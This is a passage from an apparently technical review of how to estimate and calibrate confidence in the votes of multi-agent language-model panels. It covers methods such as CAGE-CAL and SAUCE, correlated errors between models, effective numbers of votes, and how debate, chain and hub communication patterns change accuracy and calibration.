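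CAGE-CAL's best result is that it stayed nearly as well calibrated on communication patterns it had not seen in training. Huang and colleagues trained it on four of the five patterns and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each pattern. Its mean ECE rose only from 5.6% to 6.6%, and its AUROC fell only from 83.6% to 82.2%. With DISCOUQ's features, AUROC also fell only slightly, from 73.5% to 72.3%, but ECE more than doubled, from 7.1% to 15.8%. The features still ranked the answers about as well as before, but the fitted probabilities were much further from the actual rate of correct answers. An operator who changes how agents communicate would need new labels for DISCOUQ but perhaps not for CAGE-CAL.

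This test covers new communication patterns but not new kinds of question. CAGE-CAL takes the benchmark's label as an input and rescales its output separately for each benchmark, so someone with a new type of question would have to adapt it. Jiang instead tested transfer to new benchmarks with the same independent panel.

Better confidence estimates can also improve the answers. Huang and colleagues ran every question under all five patterns and kept the answer with the highest CAGE-CAL probability. That answer was right 67.2% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the best single pattern on each benchmark and 65.0% for keeping the answer with the highest vote share. The gain of about two percentage points is modest, given that the method requires running the panel five times.

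### Earlier rounds, separate models and past performance

When agents revise their answers over several rounds, the final count hides how they reached it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Probabilistic Uncertainty Estimation for Parallel Multi-Agent Reasoning Systems*, examined 10,696 debates among three copies of Qwen3-4B that ended in unanimity on MMLU-Pro questions. They counted how often individual agents had changed their answers along the way:

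| Changes of answer | Debates | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8,004 | 76.9% |
| 1 | 1,595 | 49.5% |
| 2 | 486 | 44.4% |
| 3 or more | 611 | 38.8% |

A recalibrated vote count would give all of these debates a confidence of about 0.69. Changing an answer may not cause errors, since harder questions probably produce both more changes and more mistakes. But a change is still a useful warning that the answer may be wrong.

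Their method, SAUCE, turns this history into a score with a Kalman filter, a standard technique for tracking a quantity through noisy measurements. In round $t$, let $M_t$ be the vote share and $R_t$ the agents' average uncertainty about each next token. The running estimate $\mu_t$ is

$$\mu_t = \lambda\mu_{t-1} + \alpha_t\,(M_t - \lambda\mu_{t-1}), \qquad \alpha_t = \frac{v_t}{v_t + R_t}$$

where $v_t$ is the filter's current uncertainty about its own estimate, and $\lambda$, which was 0.95 for debates, controls how much of the previous estimate survives. The estimate moves further towards the new vote share when the agents are surer of their words. The final score is the average of $\mu_t$ over all rounds.

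With the settings used for debates and $R_t = 0.25$ throughout, three agents who are unanimous in all three rounds score 0.72. Three agents who start with three different answers, then split 2–1 and finally agree score 0.42. Neither score is a probability. The estimate starts at zero, so even unanimity in every round leaves the score below 1.

On MMLU-Pro with Qwen3-4B, the last round's vote share had an AUROC of 58.4%, compared with 68.6% for the average vote share over all rounds and 77.1% for SAUCE. However, Zhang and colleagues had tuned SAUCE's settings on this model and benchmark. In four of their five other comparisons with the average vote share, SAUCE led by only 1.5 to 3.1 percentage points. In the fifth, on a very hard set of reasoning tasks, it trailed by 6 points and did no better than chance. Simply averaging the vote share over the rounds may therefore give most of the benefit.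 The gain is in ranking correct answers above wrong ones. Zhang and colleagues measured the quality of the probabilities only after Platt scaling had converted the scores to a probability scale.

If each model on the panel answers several times, one can also separate doubt within models from disagreement between them. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CoE*, define a "collaborative entropy" that adds the two:

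$$U = \frac{1}{K}\sum_i H(p_i) + \sum_i w_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_i \,\|\, \bar{p})$$

Here $p_i$ is the distribution of model $i$'s answers, grouped by meaning, $\bar{p}$ is the weighted average of these distributions, and $w_i$ is the model's weight. The first term is the average semantic entropy of the models. The second measures how far each model's distribution is from the average, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

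Suppose two models each answer "Paris" half the time and "Lyon" the other half. The first term is 1 bit and the second is zero. If instead one model always outputs "Paris" and the other always outputs "Lyon", the first term is zero and the second is 1 bit. The total is 1 bit in both cases because, with equal weights, the two terms always add up to the entropy of the averaged distribution, which is the semantic entropy of the models' pooled answers. An operator would have to look at the two terms separately to learn whether the models are individually uncertain or confidently disagree.

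On 200 TriviaQA questions with three models, the total had an AUROC of 0.772, compared with 0.687 for the average of the models' separate entropies. Counting disagreement between models therefore improved ranking, but Sun and colleagues don't report calibration error. It didn't improve the accuracy of the answers that remain as a filter removes the most uncertain ones (area under the curve of 0.121, against 0.123), so the practical value is unclear.

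Another source of information is whether each agent's answer survives a check. Martinez (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA*, prompted Qwen2.5-7B to act as four medical specialists and tested them on questions that divided them. For the check, the model answers four factual questions drawn from a specialist's reasoning, once with the reasoning in view and once without it. The specialist's stated confidence then falls in proportion to the share of answers that don't match. On 250 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, the results were:

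| | Accuracy | Mean confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist | 54.4% | 0.90 | 0.355 | 0.574 |
| One specialist, with check | 54.4% | 0.42 | 0.178 | 0.556 |
| Four specialists | 57.2% | 0.91 | 0.336 | 0.587 |
| Four specialists, with check | 59.2% | 0.57 | 0.091 | 0.630 |

For a single specialist, the check improved calibration by lowering inflated confidence, but it made the ranking slightly worse. Combining specialists without the check improved neither much. Martinez credits the check with the better calibration and the multiple agents with the better ranking, but on these questions most of the ranking gain appeared only when the two were combined.

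A vote count also treats every agent as equally trustworthy. Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, borrow a remedy from Roger Cooke's work on combining human experts' forecasts. Each model assigns a probability to every option. The method first scores the models on "seed" questions with known answers, then averages their probabilities on new questions with weights based on those scores.

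In its basic setting, a model's weight is proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the right answers, so a single confident mistake can lower the weight sharply. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.95 nine times and 0.001 once has a geometric mean of 0.48, compared with 0.8 for a model that gives it 0.8 every time. Zheng and Zhang compute the weights separately for each subject, so a model can have more weight in economics than in law.

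The weights made little difference with three strong models. With seven models of uneven quality, they raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 84.2% for a majority vote to 87.8%, about the same as the best single model on the panel, Claude Sonnet 4.6. They also cut wrong answers given with a confidence above 0.7 from 5.0% of all questions to 1.8%.

The weighted confidence scores were less well calibrated, however, with an ECE of 0.173 against 0.074 for vote share. On MMLU, the ECE was 0.155 against 0.073. Most of the weighted panel's MMLU calibration error must be underconfidence, since the panel was wrong on only 5.7% of the questions. Zheng and Zhang don't report AUROC, so we can't tell how much the weights improved the ranking. But an operator who uses this method already has labelled seed questions for each subject, and could set some aside to rescale the confidence scores.

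## How independent the agents' errors are

Suppose five agents answer two-option questions. On 90% of the questions, each agent is right with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The other 10% involve a misconception that all the agents share, and each agent gets these wrong with probability 0.9. Someone who sees only the votes can't tell which kind of question the agents were answering.

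Overall, each agent is right 82% of the time. An operator who knows this and assumes independent errors would use the jury theorem's margin formula and conclude that a unanimous answer is right 99.95% of the time. The actual figure is 90%, because the agents are unanimous equally often on both kinds of question, so one unanimous answer in ten repeats the misconception.

Adding agents doesn't help. If fifty agents are unanimous, almost certainly either they all knew the answer or they all fell for the misconception, and the odds between these explanations are still nine to one.

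| Votes | Share of questions | Vote share | Independence formula | Actually right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 8% | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 4–1 | 33% | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 5–0 | 59% | 1.00 | 0.9995 | 0.90 |

Recalibration on labelled questions would replace the vote shares with the correct figures in the last column, but it could not make the votes better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The votes have an AUROC of 0.53, barely better than chance, whereas five independent agents that are each right 82% of the time would have an AUROC of 0.87.

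### The effective number of votes

The error correlation between two agents is the ordinary correlation coefficient between their marks, where an agent's mark is 1 on each question it gets wrong and 0 on the rest. Statisticians call this coefficient φ when the marks are binary. In the example, two agents are both wrong on the same 9% of questions, compared with 3.2% if their errors were independent, and φ is 0.39.

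The effective number of votes turns the average φ of a panel of $k$ agents into a count of independent agents:

$$k_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\varphi}$$

The formula comes from survey sampling, where people from the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers. Averaging $k$ independent marks divides their variance by $k$, but averaging correlated marks divides it only by $k_{\mathrm{eff}}$. This effective number of votes is $k$ when φ = 0 and 1 when φ = 1. For values of φ in between, it approaches 1/φ as the panel grows. The five agents in the example are worth 1.95 independent votes, and adding more agents like them could not raise that above 2.6.

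*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found almost exactly this correlation in a real panel. Nine models from seven families, among them GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli took the majority label of 100 human annotators as the right answer. The mean φ was 0.391, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Groups of five of these models were already equivalent to 1.96 on average.

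The nine models all agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of these, although independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right on more than 99.9%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but we would expect fewer than one such item if their errors were independent. Unanimity was still a useful sign that an answer was correct, because the majority was right on only 63.1% of the items where at least one model disagreed.

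The panel was 72.0% accurate overall, about the same as its best member at 71.8%. In Kohli's simulation, a panel of independent judges with the same individual error patterns reached about 94%. On two further sets of 1,000 items, the real panel scored 77.7% and 88.7%, below its best member's 84.2% and 91.2%. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and sampling at a higher temperature hardly changed the correlation, but asking the models to reason step by step raised it to 0.456.

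Kohli also tried to close the gap to independent voting with better ways of combining the votes. One method weighted the judges by their accuracy on labelled items, and another, Dawid–Skene, estimated each judge's typical mistakes from the votes alone. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap on any dataset. A third method, which chose weights to minimize correlated error, closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a plain majority vote on another.

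Kohli's conclusion that no weighting scheme can overcome the correlation is slightly too strong, because giving all the weight to the best judge would have closed 46% of the gap on the dataset where the panel scored 77.7%. But finding the best judge requires labelled questions, and an operator who has found it may not need the other eight judges.

The effective number of votes describes the variance of an average, and it can't be used to calculate the reliability of a unanimous vote. That reliability depends on how often the agents all fail together, which the correlation between pairs doesn't determine. In the example, putting the limit of 2.6 votes into the margin formula would give a unanimous answer a 98% chance of being right, when the true figure is 90%.

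### How correlation affects vote share

Correlated errors also limit how much voting can improve accuracy. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 yes/no votes from 28 models that checked factual claims, solutions to maths problems, programs and answers to TruthfulQA questions. In their theoretical model, an agent errs on a question when its hidden score for that question crosses a threshold. The score combines a component shared by all agents with one specific to that agent, and the latent correlation $\rho$ is the fraction of the score's variance that comes from the shared component.

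Among open-weight models from different families, the latent correlation averaged about 0.59. For agents that are right 80% of the time, this corresponds to a φ of about 0.36, close to Kohli's figure. If every agent has accuracy $p$ (above one half), the error rate of an infinitely large majority is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $p = 0.8$ and $\rho = 0.59$, this comes to 14%. Unlimited voting would therefore remove only about a third of a single agent's 20% error rate.

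Under these conditions, vote share is a good estimate of the probability that the majority is right. Suppose a very large panel of such agents answers questions with two equally likely options. The majority is right 61% of the time when the panel splits 60–40, 82% when it splits 80–20, and 91% when it splits 90–10. If the agents were independent, the vote share of so large a panel would greatly underestimate how often the majority is right.

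The close match is a coincidence. With the same latent correlation, the majority in an 80–20 split is right 91% of the time if the agents are 90% accurate, and 72% of the time if they are 70% accurate. Correlation lowers the chance that a majority of a given size is right, but whether that chance is above or below the vote share depends on the agents' accuracy. This may partly explain why vote share is too low on some benchmarks and too high on others.

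An operator with labelled questions can measure the correlations between agents' errors and use them directly. Li and Hai estimated these correlations on half of their items and predicted the loss from various committees' errors on the other half. The predictions explained 96.7% of the variation in loss, compared with 84.0% for predictions that assumed independence. Using them to choose how many votes to require for approval reduced the loss by 16% relative to a simple majority. Most of that reduction came from accounting for which kind of mistake was worse, and less than a fifth came from the correlations.

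### Wrong together and wrong in the same way

For two agents with error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$, the probability that both are wrong is

$$e_1 e_2 + \varphi\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}$$

If two agents with error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$ err independently, both are wrong $e_1 e_2$ of the time. Positive correlation between their errors raises this rate, up to the smaller of the two error rates. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the example of error rates of 10% and 5%. Both agents are wrong 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent, but 5% of the time if the better agent errs only where the other does. The individual error rates therefore leave a tenfold uncertainty about how often the agents agree on a wrong answer.

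One study tested pairs drawn from 15 open-weight models on whether they accepted or rejected fixed claims. For the median pair on each of three datasets, between 8% and 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false. On a fourth dataset, of simple factual statements such as comparisons of numbers, the figure was below 3%.

Some of these shared errors can be detected without labels. Gorbett and colleagues asked each model about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models accept both claims, they must both be wrong about the same one. After a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, this check detected between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' outputs, depending on the dataset. It can't detect errors where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, because their answers are consistent.

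With more than two options, agents can get the same question wrong but give different answers. This splits the vote, so the operator sees low confidence. The panel is wrong with high confidence only when the agents choose the same wrong answer.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models give the same wrong answer, using the answers of more than 350 models on two public leaderboards. On the Helm leaderboard, whose questions have four options, two models that were both wrong gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard where most questions have ten options, they gave the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong.

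One pair of models on Helm, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no public statement that connects the two. In a panel that included both, they would in practice count as one vote.

The comparison with random choice probably exaggerates how much the models have in common, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. If one of three wrong options attracts 70% of all mistakes and the others 15% each, two independent agents that are both wrong will give the same answer 54% of the time, not far from the 60% on Helm. Whatever the cause, the wrong votes concentrate on one option.

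Models also make the same errors in a specialized field. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. On average, the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. This figure is inflated if it includes questions that only one model missed, because a single model always agrees with itself. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

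Voting improved on the average member, which was right 75% of the time. But fifteen independent models of that accuracy would have reached about 98% by voting, so correlated errors explain most of the panel's shortfall. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote count doesn't show which one.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often every model fails on the same problem. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems without answer options, all 67 models from 21 providers were wrong on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%. A vote among them can't be right on more than 94.8% of the problems, because no model proposes the right answer to those 17.

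An estimate based on the correlations between pairs of models put the figure at only about 2%. Chen shows that no such estimate can be reliable, because panels with identical pairwise correlations can fail together at different rates. For example, if three agents are each wrong half the time and their errors are fully independent, all three are wrong on 12.5% of questions. If instead either exactly one agent or all three are wrong on each question, with the four possible patterns equally likely, each agent is still wrong half the time and each pair is still uncorrelated, but all three are wrong on 25% of questions.

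The underestimate grew with the size of the pool, from nothing for two models to a factor of 2.5 for all 67. Chen explains this with a model much like the misconception example, in which every agent gets a few questions wrong and the agents err independently on the rest. Pairwise correlation averages over both kinds of question, so it gives little weight to the few that every agent gets wrong, which matter most in a large panel.

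How often all the models fail together depends heavily on the form of the question. Chen asked 79 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA-Diamond benchmark with and without answer options. All the models were wrong on 10 questions (12.7%) without options and on none with them. Luck explains part of this difference, because when dozens of models choose among four options, at least one will usually pick the right answer even if none knows it. Chen's measure also doesn't capture whether the models' wrong answers agree. On open questions they may differ, which would divide the vote and lower the panel's confidence.

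### Whether mixed panels are more independent

The obvious way to reduce correlation is to use different models. How much this helps depends on what the mixed panel replaces. Three experiments with different measures of correlation show a clear improvement over asking one model repeatedly. One of them, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026), had 15 open-weight models estimate quantities that nobody can look up exactly, and measured their errors in powers of ten.

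| Experiment | Same model, repeated | Different models |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, right or wrong answers | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Li and Hai, latent correlation | 0.84 | about 0.59 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič, numerical estimates | 0.91 | 0.59 |

Repeated samples from one model make nearly the same errors. In Li and Hai's experiment, taking a majority vote of three samples barely reduced the cost of errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that averaging the estimates of thirty agents using the same model gave an error only 1.7% lower than a single agent's in the median case.

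Lower correlation between errors brings a modest gain in accuracy, provided the models are about equally good. Chen compared three answers from the best model with answers from three different models of similar accuracy, and the mixed panel was right 2.7 percentage points more often on average. Chen also tested every possible trio from 15 models of unequal quality. On hard questions, majority voting was on average 10 points less accurate than the trio's best member. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that mixing five similar models reduced error by 6.6% relative to teams that each used only one of those models, but no mixture beat the most accurate model.

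A mixed panel can be worthwhile for its confidence scores even if its answers are no better. In Jiang's mixed panel of three Qwen and two Llama agents, vote share separated correct answers from incorrect ones much better than in the all-Qwen panel on TruthfulQA, and slightly better on StrategyQA, where its AUROC was 0.675 instead of 0.647. Disagreements in the mixed panel were more informative about whether the majority was right, though they were less frequent, occurring on 49% of TruthfulQA questions instead of 54% and on 46% of StrategyQA questions instead of 53%.

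Greater independence may not be the whole explanation. If Jiang numbered the agents in the order in which the paper lists their roles, Llama took over the devil's advocate role, which is prompted to consider why the obvious answer might be wrong. A smaller model that follows this instruction less closely would raise fewer pointless objections, and that alone could make the votes more informative. Rotating the models through the roles would separate the two effects.

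In a regression on 4,325 pairs of agents, Huang and colleagues found that pairs with the same underlying model had an error correlation 10 percentage points higher than otherwise similar pairs with different models. Sharing a prompting style added only 1 point. These figures suggest that using five models would reduce error correlation much more than giving one model five role prompts.

However, they also report that sharing a model explains 0.00% of the variation in correlation, which is inconsistent with a 10-point effect. About a fifth of the pairs shared a model, so, judging by the regression's other results, a 10-point difference should explain about 5% of the variation. One of the two numbers is presumably a mistake. The paper's correlation maps often show higher values among agents with the same model, which supports the 10-point effect, but its size remains uncertain.

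Once a panel uses different models, choosing them from different companies or families adds little independence. In Kohli's panel, φ was only 0.047 higher for two models from the same family than for two from different families. The three most strongly correlated pairs were all from different families, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation (0.603). Keeping only the best judge from each of the seven families lowered the effective number of votes from 2.18 to 1.93.

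Li and Hai found no clear effect of model family after adjusting for capability. Manrique and colleagues found a similar pattern when they grouped models by how often they chose the same option on Colombian legal questions. The groups followed ability more than manufacturer. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 fell in the same group as Gemini 3.1 Pro rather than with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kim and colleagues did find that models from the same company agreed on more of their errors, but only by 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 on the Hugging Face leaderboard.

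Gorbett and colleagues show why even a real drop in correlation may achieve little. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a different way of reading the models' judgments, it rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. (Both sets of figures come from simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity, so they may not carry over exactly to written answers.)

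Under the formula for joint error, two agents that are each wrong 20% of the time are both wrong on 9.8% of questions if φ is 0.36 and on 8.2% if φ is 0.26. With no correlation, they would still both be wrong on 4%. If the agents with the lower φ are slightly less accurate, each wrong 21% of the time, their joint error rises to 8.7%. Joint error ranged from 0.5% to 29% across the pairs that Gorbett and colleagues tested, so an operator would do better to measure particular pairs on labelled questions than to choose them by family.

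### Difficult questions or shared mistakes

Researchers disagree about why models fail on the same questions. The models may have learned the same falsehoods from similar training data, or some questions may be harder than others, so that even unrelated models tend to fail on them.

Kohli attributes little of the gap between the panel and independent voting to the difficulty of the items. Each item had been labelled by 100 people, and Kohli used their disagreement to measure its difficulty. On the main dataset, allowing for three levels of difficulty explained 6.8% of the gap, and allowing for ten explained 13.5%. At least two-thirds of the gap remained on every dataset. Even on the 179 items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine models were worth only 2.67 independent votes.

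Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from a much larger collection of 395 models and 27,842 questions. The median pair of models had a chance-adjusted agreement of 0.498, where zero means no more overlap than their individual accuracies would produce. Zinner then fitted an item-response model, which estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability from right and wrong answers. After this adjustment, the median remaining correlation was practically zero, at −0.018. Because the two statistics measure different things, the drop between them is only a rough guide to how much difficulty explains. In a new panel of ten models answering 1,500 fresh questions, a small correlation of 0.068 remained between models from different families.

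Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, found a similar result in the leaderboard data that Kim and colleagues had used. Once they accounted for question difficulty, the excess correlation between language models shrank substantially, and for some pairs it changed from strongly positive to slightly negative. But they also show why this result isn't conclusive.

An item-response model estimates each question's difficulty from the models' own failures. If all the models share a misconception, they all fail on the questions it affects, and the method treats those questions as difficult. A collection of similar models would therefore appear to have no shared errors. Jo and colleagues demonstrated this by analysing only OpenAI's models. The correlations among them fell to the level of noise, because the estimates reflected what was difficult for OpenAI's models. The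 correlations reappeared when Jo and colleagues added models from other companies.

They also prove that any pattern of right and wrong answers can look independent under some set of question-specific probabilities. Whether two models share errors thus depends on which differences between questions the analyst treats as legitimate. In the misconception example, the five agents err independently within each kind of question, so an analyst who calls the misconception questions "difficult" will find no remaining correlation. But an analyst who measures difficulty by human disagreement may find those questions easy and conclude that the agents share a mistake.

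This largely reconciles Kohli's results with Zinner's, although the two also used different models and tasks. Kohli used a measure of difficulty based on people, while Zinner used one based on models. If models regularly fail on questions that people find easy, human difficulty will explain little and model-based difficulty will explain almost everything.

Agents' errors can be independent in this sense and still be mostly shared, as Fortuna and Bertalanič found in an estimation experiment. After subtracting each model's average error on a question, they found practically no correlation between agents on the same team. But that average error accounted for 91% of the variance, and averaging more answers from the same model can't remove it. The errors were also correlated across models. They don't claim to know whether the cause is similar training text, the way the questions were written or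 mistakes in the answer key, though an audit suggests the answer key plays a minor role.

Some joint failures have simpler causes, such as missing information or a flawed question. Among the ten hardest legal questions, Manrique and colleagues found two about a resolution whose text the models had not received, one about a court ruling from after their training data ended, and one with a contradictory answer option. At least 14 of the 15 models failed each of these four questions, but a shared misconception seems an unlikely cause.

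The cause of the agents' errors doesn't change the probability that an answer is right for someone who sees only the vote. If nine out of ten unanimous answers are right, confidence in a unanimous answer should be 0.9, whether the wrong one comes from a falsehood in the training data, a missing document or a badly worded question. In each case the agents' errors have a common source, so further votes for the wrong answer add no new evidence.

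How the agents fail matters more. Suppose that on the troublesome 10% of questions they guess between the two options instead of leaning towards the wrong one. Each agent is then right 86% of the time overall, and the independence formula gives an error rate of about 1 in 8,700 for a unanimous vote of five. The true rate is 1 in 170, roughly fifty times as high. Questions that are merely hard can therefore make an operator far too confident in a unanimous vote, even if the agents share no false belief. But guessing rarely produces unanimity in a large panel, so the error rate of a unanimous vote falls to about 1 in 3,200 with ten agents, whereas it stays at 1 in 10 if they share a misconception.

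The choice of remedy depends on the cause of the shared error. Adding a model trained on different material might catch a falsehood that the other agents share, but it wouldn't help with a question about a document that no agent was given. A unanimous wrong vote looks the same in both cases, so an operator has to read the questions the panel got wrong to decide which remedy to try.

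## What happens to the vote when agents see each other's answers

Agents that never communicate can still agree on a wrong answer because they share a misconception. When agents can read each other's answers, they may also vote for an answer simply because others gave it. The final count gives these votes the same weight as votes based on an agent's own attempt at the question.

A thought experiment with twenty agents shows how much evidence a vote can lose when agents see each other's answers. Each agent first judges independently which of two answers is right, with a 0.7 probability of being correct. The agents then vote in turn, seeing the earlier votes but not the reasoning behind them. Each votes for the answer favoured by the combined evidence of those votes and its own judgment. If that evidence is balanced, it follows its own judgment.

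The first agent follows its own judgment. The second does too, even if it disagrees with the first, because the evidence is then balanced. If the first two agree, the third should vote with them whatever its own judgment, since two judgments outweigh one. Its vote therefore adds no information, so every later agent faces the same choice. The result is a 20–0 vote that rests on two judgments and is right with probability $0.7^2/(0.7^2+0.3^2)$, or 0.84. If the first two disagree, their votes cancel and the process starts again with the next pair.

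| | Independent votes | Votes in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Majority right | 97% | 84% |
| Average vote share | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| ECE of vote share | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| AUROC of vote share | 0.95 | 0.50 |

When agents vote one after another and can see earlier answers, the majority is less accurate than when they vote independently. Vote share also fails to separate right answers from wrong ones, since 20–0 and 17–3 results are both right 84% of the time. Expected calibration error (ECE) still falls by more than half, because vote share understated the panel's accuracy by 27 percentage points when agents voted independently. Seeing earlier answers increases agreement, which brings vote share closer to the panel's accuracy even though the increase doesn't help identify right answers.

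### Five communication patterns

Real agents are less disciplined than this, and they may gain something from what they read. Huang and colleagues measured the effect by running the same agents under five communication patterns:

- **Independent:** twenty agents answer alone.
- **Debate:** all twenty read everyone else's independent answers, and only their second answers count.
- **Chain:** the twenty agents answer in turn, in an order that changes from run to run, so the first sees no answers and the last sees nineteen.
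- **Hub:** nineteen agents answer alone, and one reads all their answers before giving its own.
- **Tree:** eight agents answer alone, four more each read two of those answers, two more each read two of the four, and a final agent reads the last two. All fifteen answers count.

They then used a regression to estimate how much each pattern adds to the error correlation between two agents. For agents with different models and prompting styles, the correlation without communication was 35.4%. The last column below gives the effective number of votes calculated from each correlation.

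| Pattern | Added correlation (percentage points) | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | – | 2.6 |
| Hub | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Tree | 6.8 | 2.2 |
| Debate | 11.8 | 2.0 |
| Chain | 17.9 | 1.8 |

The same regression gave consistent figures for the communication patterns, though not for the effect of sharing a model. The hub pattern adds little correlation because only one agent in twenty reads the others' answers. That agent also has only one vote, so it can rarely change the majority answer.

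Huang and colleagues attribute the ranking of the patterns to how many answers the agents see. This doesn't explain why chains rank above debates, since an agent reads nineteen answers in a debate and an average of nine and a half in a chain. A more likely reason is that debating agents commit to their own answers before reading their peers' answers, which were also given independently. In a chain, the answers an agent reads may already be copied from earlier ones, so one early mistake can spread through the whole panel.

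### Corrected votes and corrupted votes

Higher correlation could mean that agents correct each other's mistakes or that they spread them. To find out which, Huang and colleagues compared each agent's answer after communication with the answer it gave to the same question when working alone. The table shows the percentage of initially right answers that became wrong, and the percentage of initially wrong answers that became right:

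| | Right to wrong: hub | Debate | Chain | Wrong to right: hub | Debate | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 6.3 | 5.4 | 7.1 | 15.9 | 39.6 | 35.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 23.1 | 25.6 | 31.7 | 6.0 | 11.1 | 9.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 17.1 | 19.2 | 21.5 | 12.7 | 20.2 | 21.8 |
| GSM8K | 6.0 | 5.9 | 6.1 | 24.9 | 54.7 | 54.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 13.3 | 15.0 | 15.7 | 19.8 | 28.7 | 28.9 |

On GSM8K, more than half of the agents that made an arithmetic mistake when working alone got the right answer in a debate or chain. On TruthfulQA, nearly a third of the agents that were right when working alone were wrong in a chain.

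The hub columns suggest that many of these changes are random, although Huang and colleagues attribute them to communication. Nineteen of the twenty agents in the hub pattern read no other agent's answer, so almost all the changes in that pattern must come from agents answering differently when run a second time. In a chain on TruthfulQA, 31.7% of agents went from right to wrong, but about 23 percentage points of that would probably have occurred without communication. On GSM8K, communication seems to have turned almost no right answers wrong, while the rate of corrections more than doubled.

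The TruthfulQA figures are even smaller as shares of all answers. Agents working alone were right about 22% of the time, judging by the rates above and the change in accuracy that Huang and colleagues report. Out of every 100 answers, a chain therefore turned about 6.8 from right to wrong and 7.4 from wrong to right, compared with 5.0 and 4.7 in the hub pattern. The agents' accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in either pattern.

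Yet Huang and colleagues describe the calibration of chains on TruthfulQA as "catastrophic". This is probably because agents switched from one wrong answer to another, which neither rate counts. When agents start with different wrong answers and end with the same one, their accuracy doesn't change but their vote share rises. Nearly four in five answers were wrong to begin with, so there were many opportunities for this to happen.

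The final vote count does not show which agents changed their answers or why. Suppose two panels of five agents each begin with a 3–2 split and end with a 5–0 vote, which gives both a vote share of 1.00. In one panel, the two dissenters switch because they find a mistake in their arithmetic. In the other, the two dissenters are right but give way to a popular misconception.

If dissenters join the majority whether or not it is right, the panel's answer stays the same. A 3–2 vote that was right 70% of the time becomes a 5–0 vote that is still right only 70% of the time, so the panel is now overconfident by 30 percentage points. An operator can detect this only with the votes from before the discussion, which is why calibrators such as CAGE-CAL compare the panel with a version of itself that did not communicate.

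### When discussion improves calibration

Communication did not make vote share less calibrated overall. Averaged over the five benchmarks, its ECE was lower after debate than without any communication:

| Pattern | Mean ECE (%) | Standard deviation across benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 14.6 | 8.3 |
| Tree | 14.8 | 6.1 |
| Hub | 17.6 | 8.0 |
| Independent | 18.0 | 8.6 |
| Chain | 19.5 | 16.3 |

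With only five benchmarks, a difference of three or four percentage points between patterns is weak evidence that one is better in general. The variation across benchmarks for chains is more informative, because their vote share was well calibrated on TriviaQA but very badly calibrated on TruthfulQA. Their average therefore doesn't reflect how well calibrated they were on either benchmark.

Results on GSM8K show how debate can reduce calibration error while making agents less independent. Agents working alone were right about 81% of the time, but the majority answer was right about 95% of the time, so vote share understated the majority's accuracy. After a debate, individual agents were right about 86% of the time, presumably because most of those who changed their minds joined a majority that was already right. Average support for the right answer therefore moved about six percentage points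 closer to the majority's accuracy.

On open-ended TruthfulQA, the same process worsens calibration. The majority is usually wrong and its vote share is already too high, so each agent that joins it widens the gap between vote share and accuracy. Whether discussion helps calibration depends largely on whether the independent votes were underconfident, which an operator can check on labelled questions before letting the agents discuss their answers.

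A lower ECE also doesn't show that agreement has become better evidence. In the thought experiment with twenty agents, voting in turn reduced the ECE from 0.27 to 0.12 but destroyed the ranking. Recalibrating the independent votes would have removed the same underconfidence without losing information.

### What debate adds to a vote

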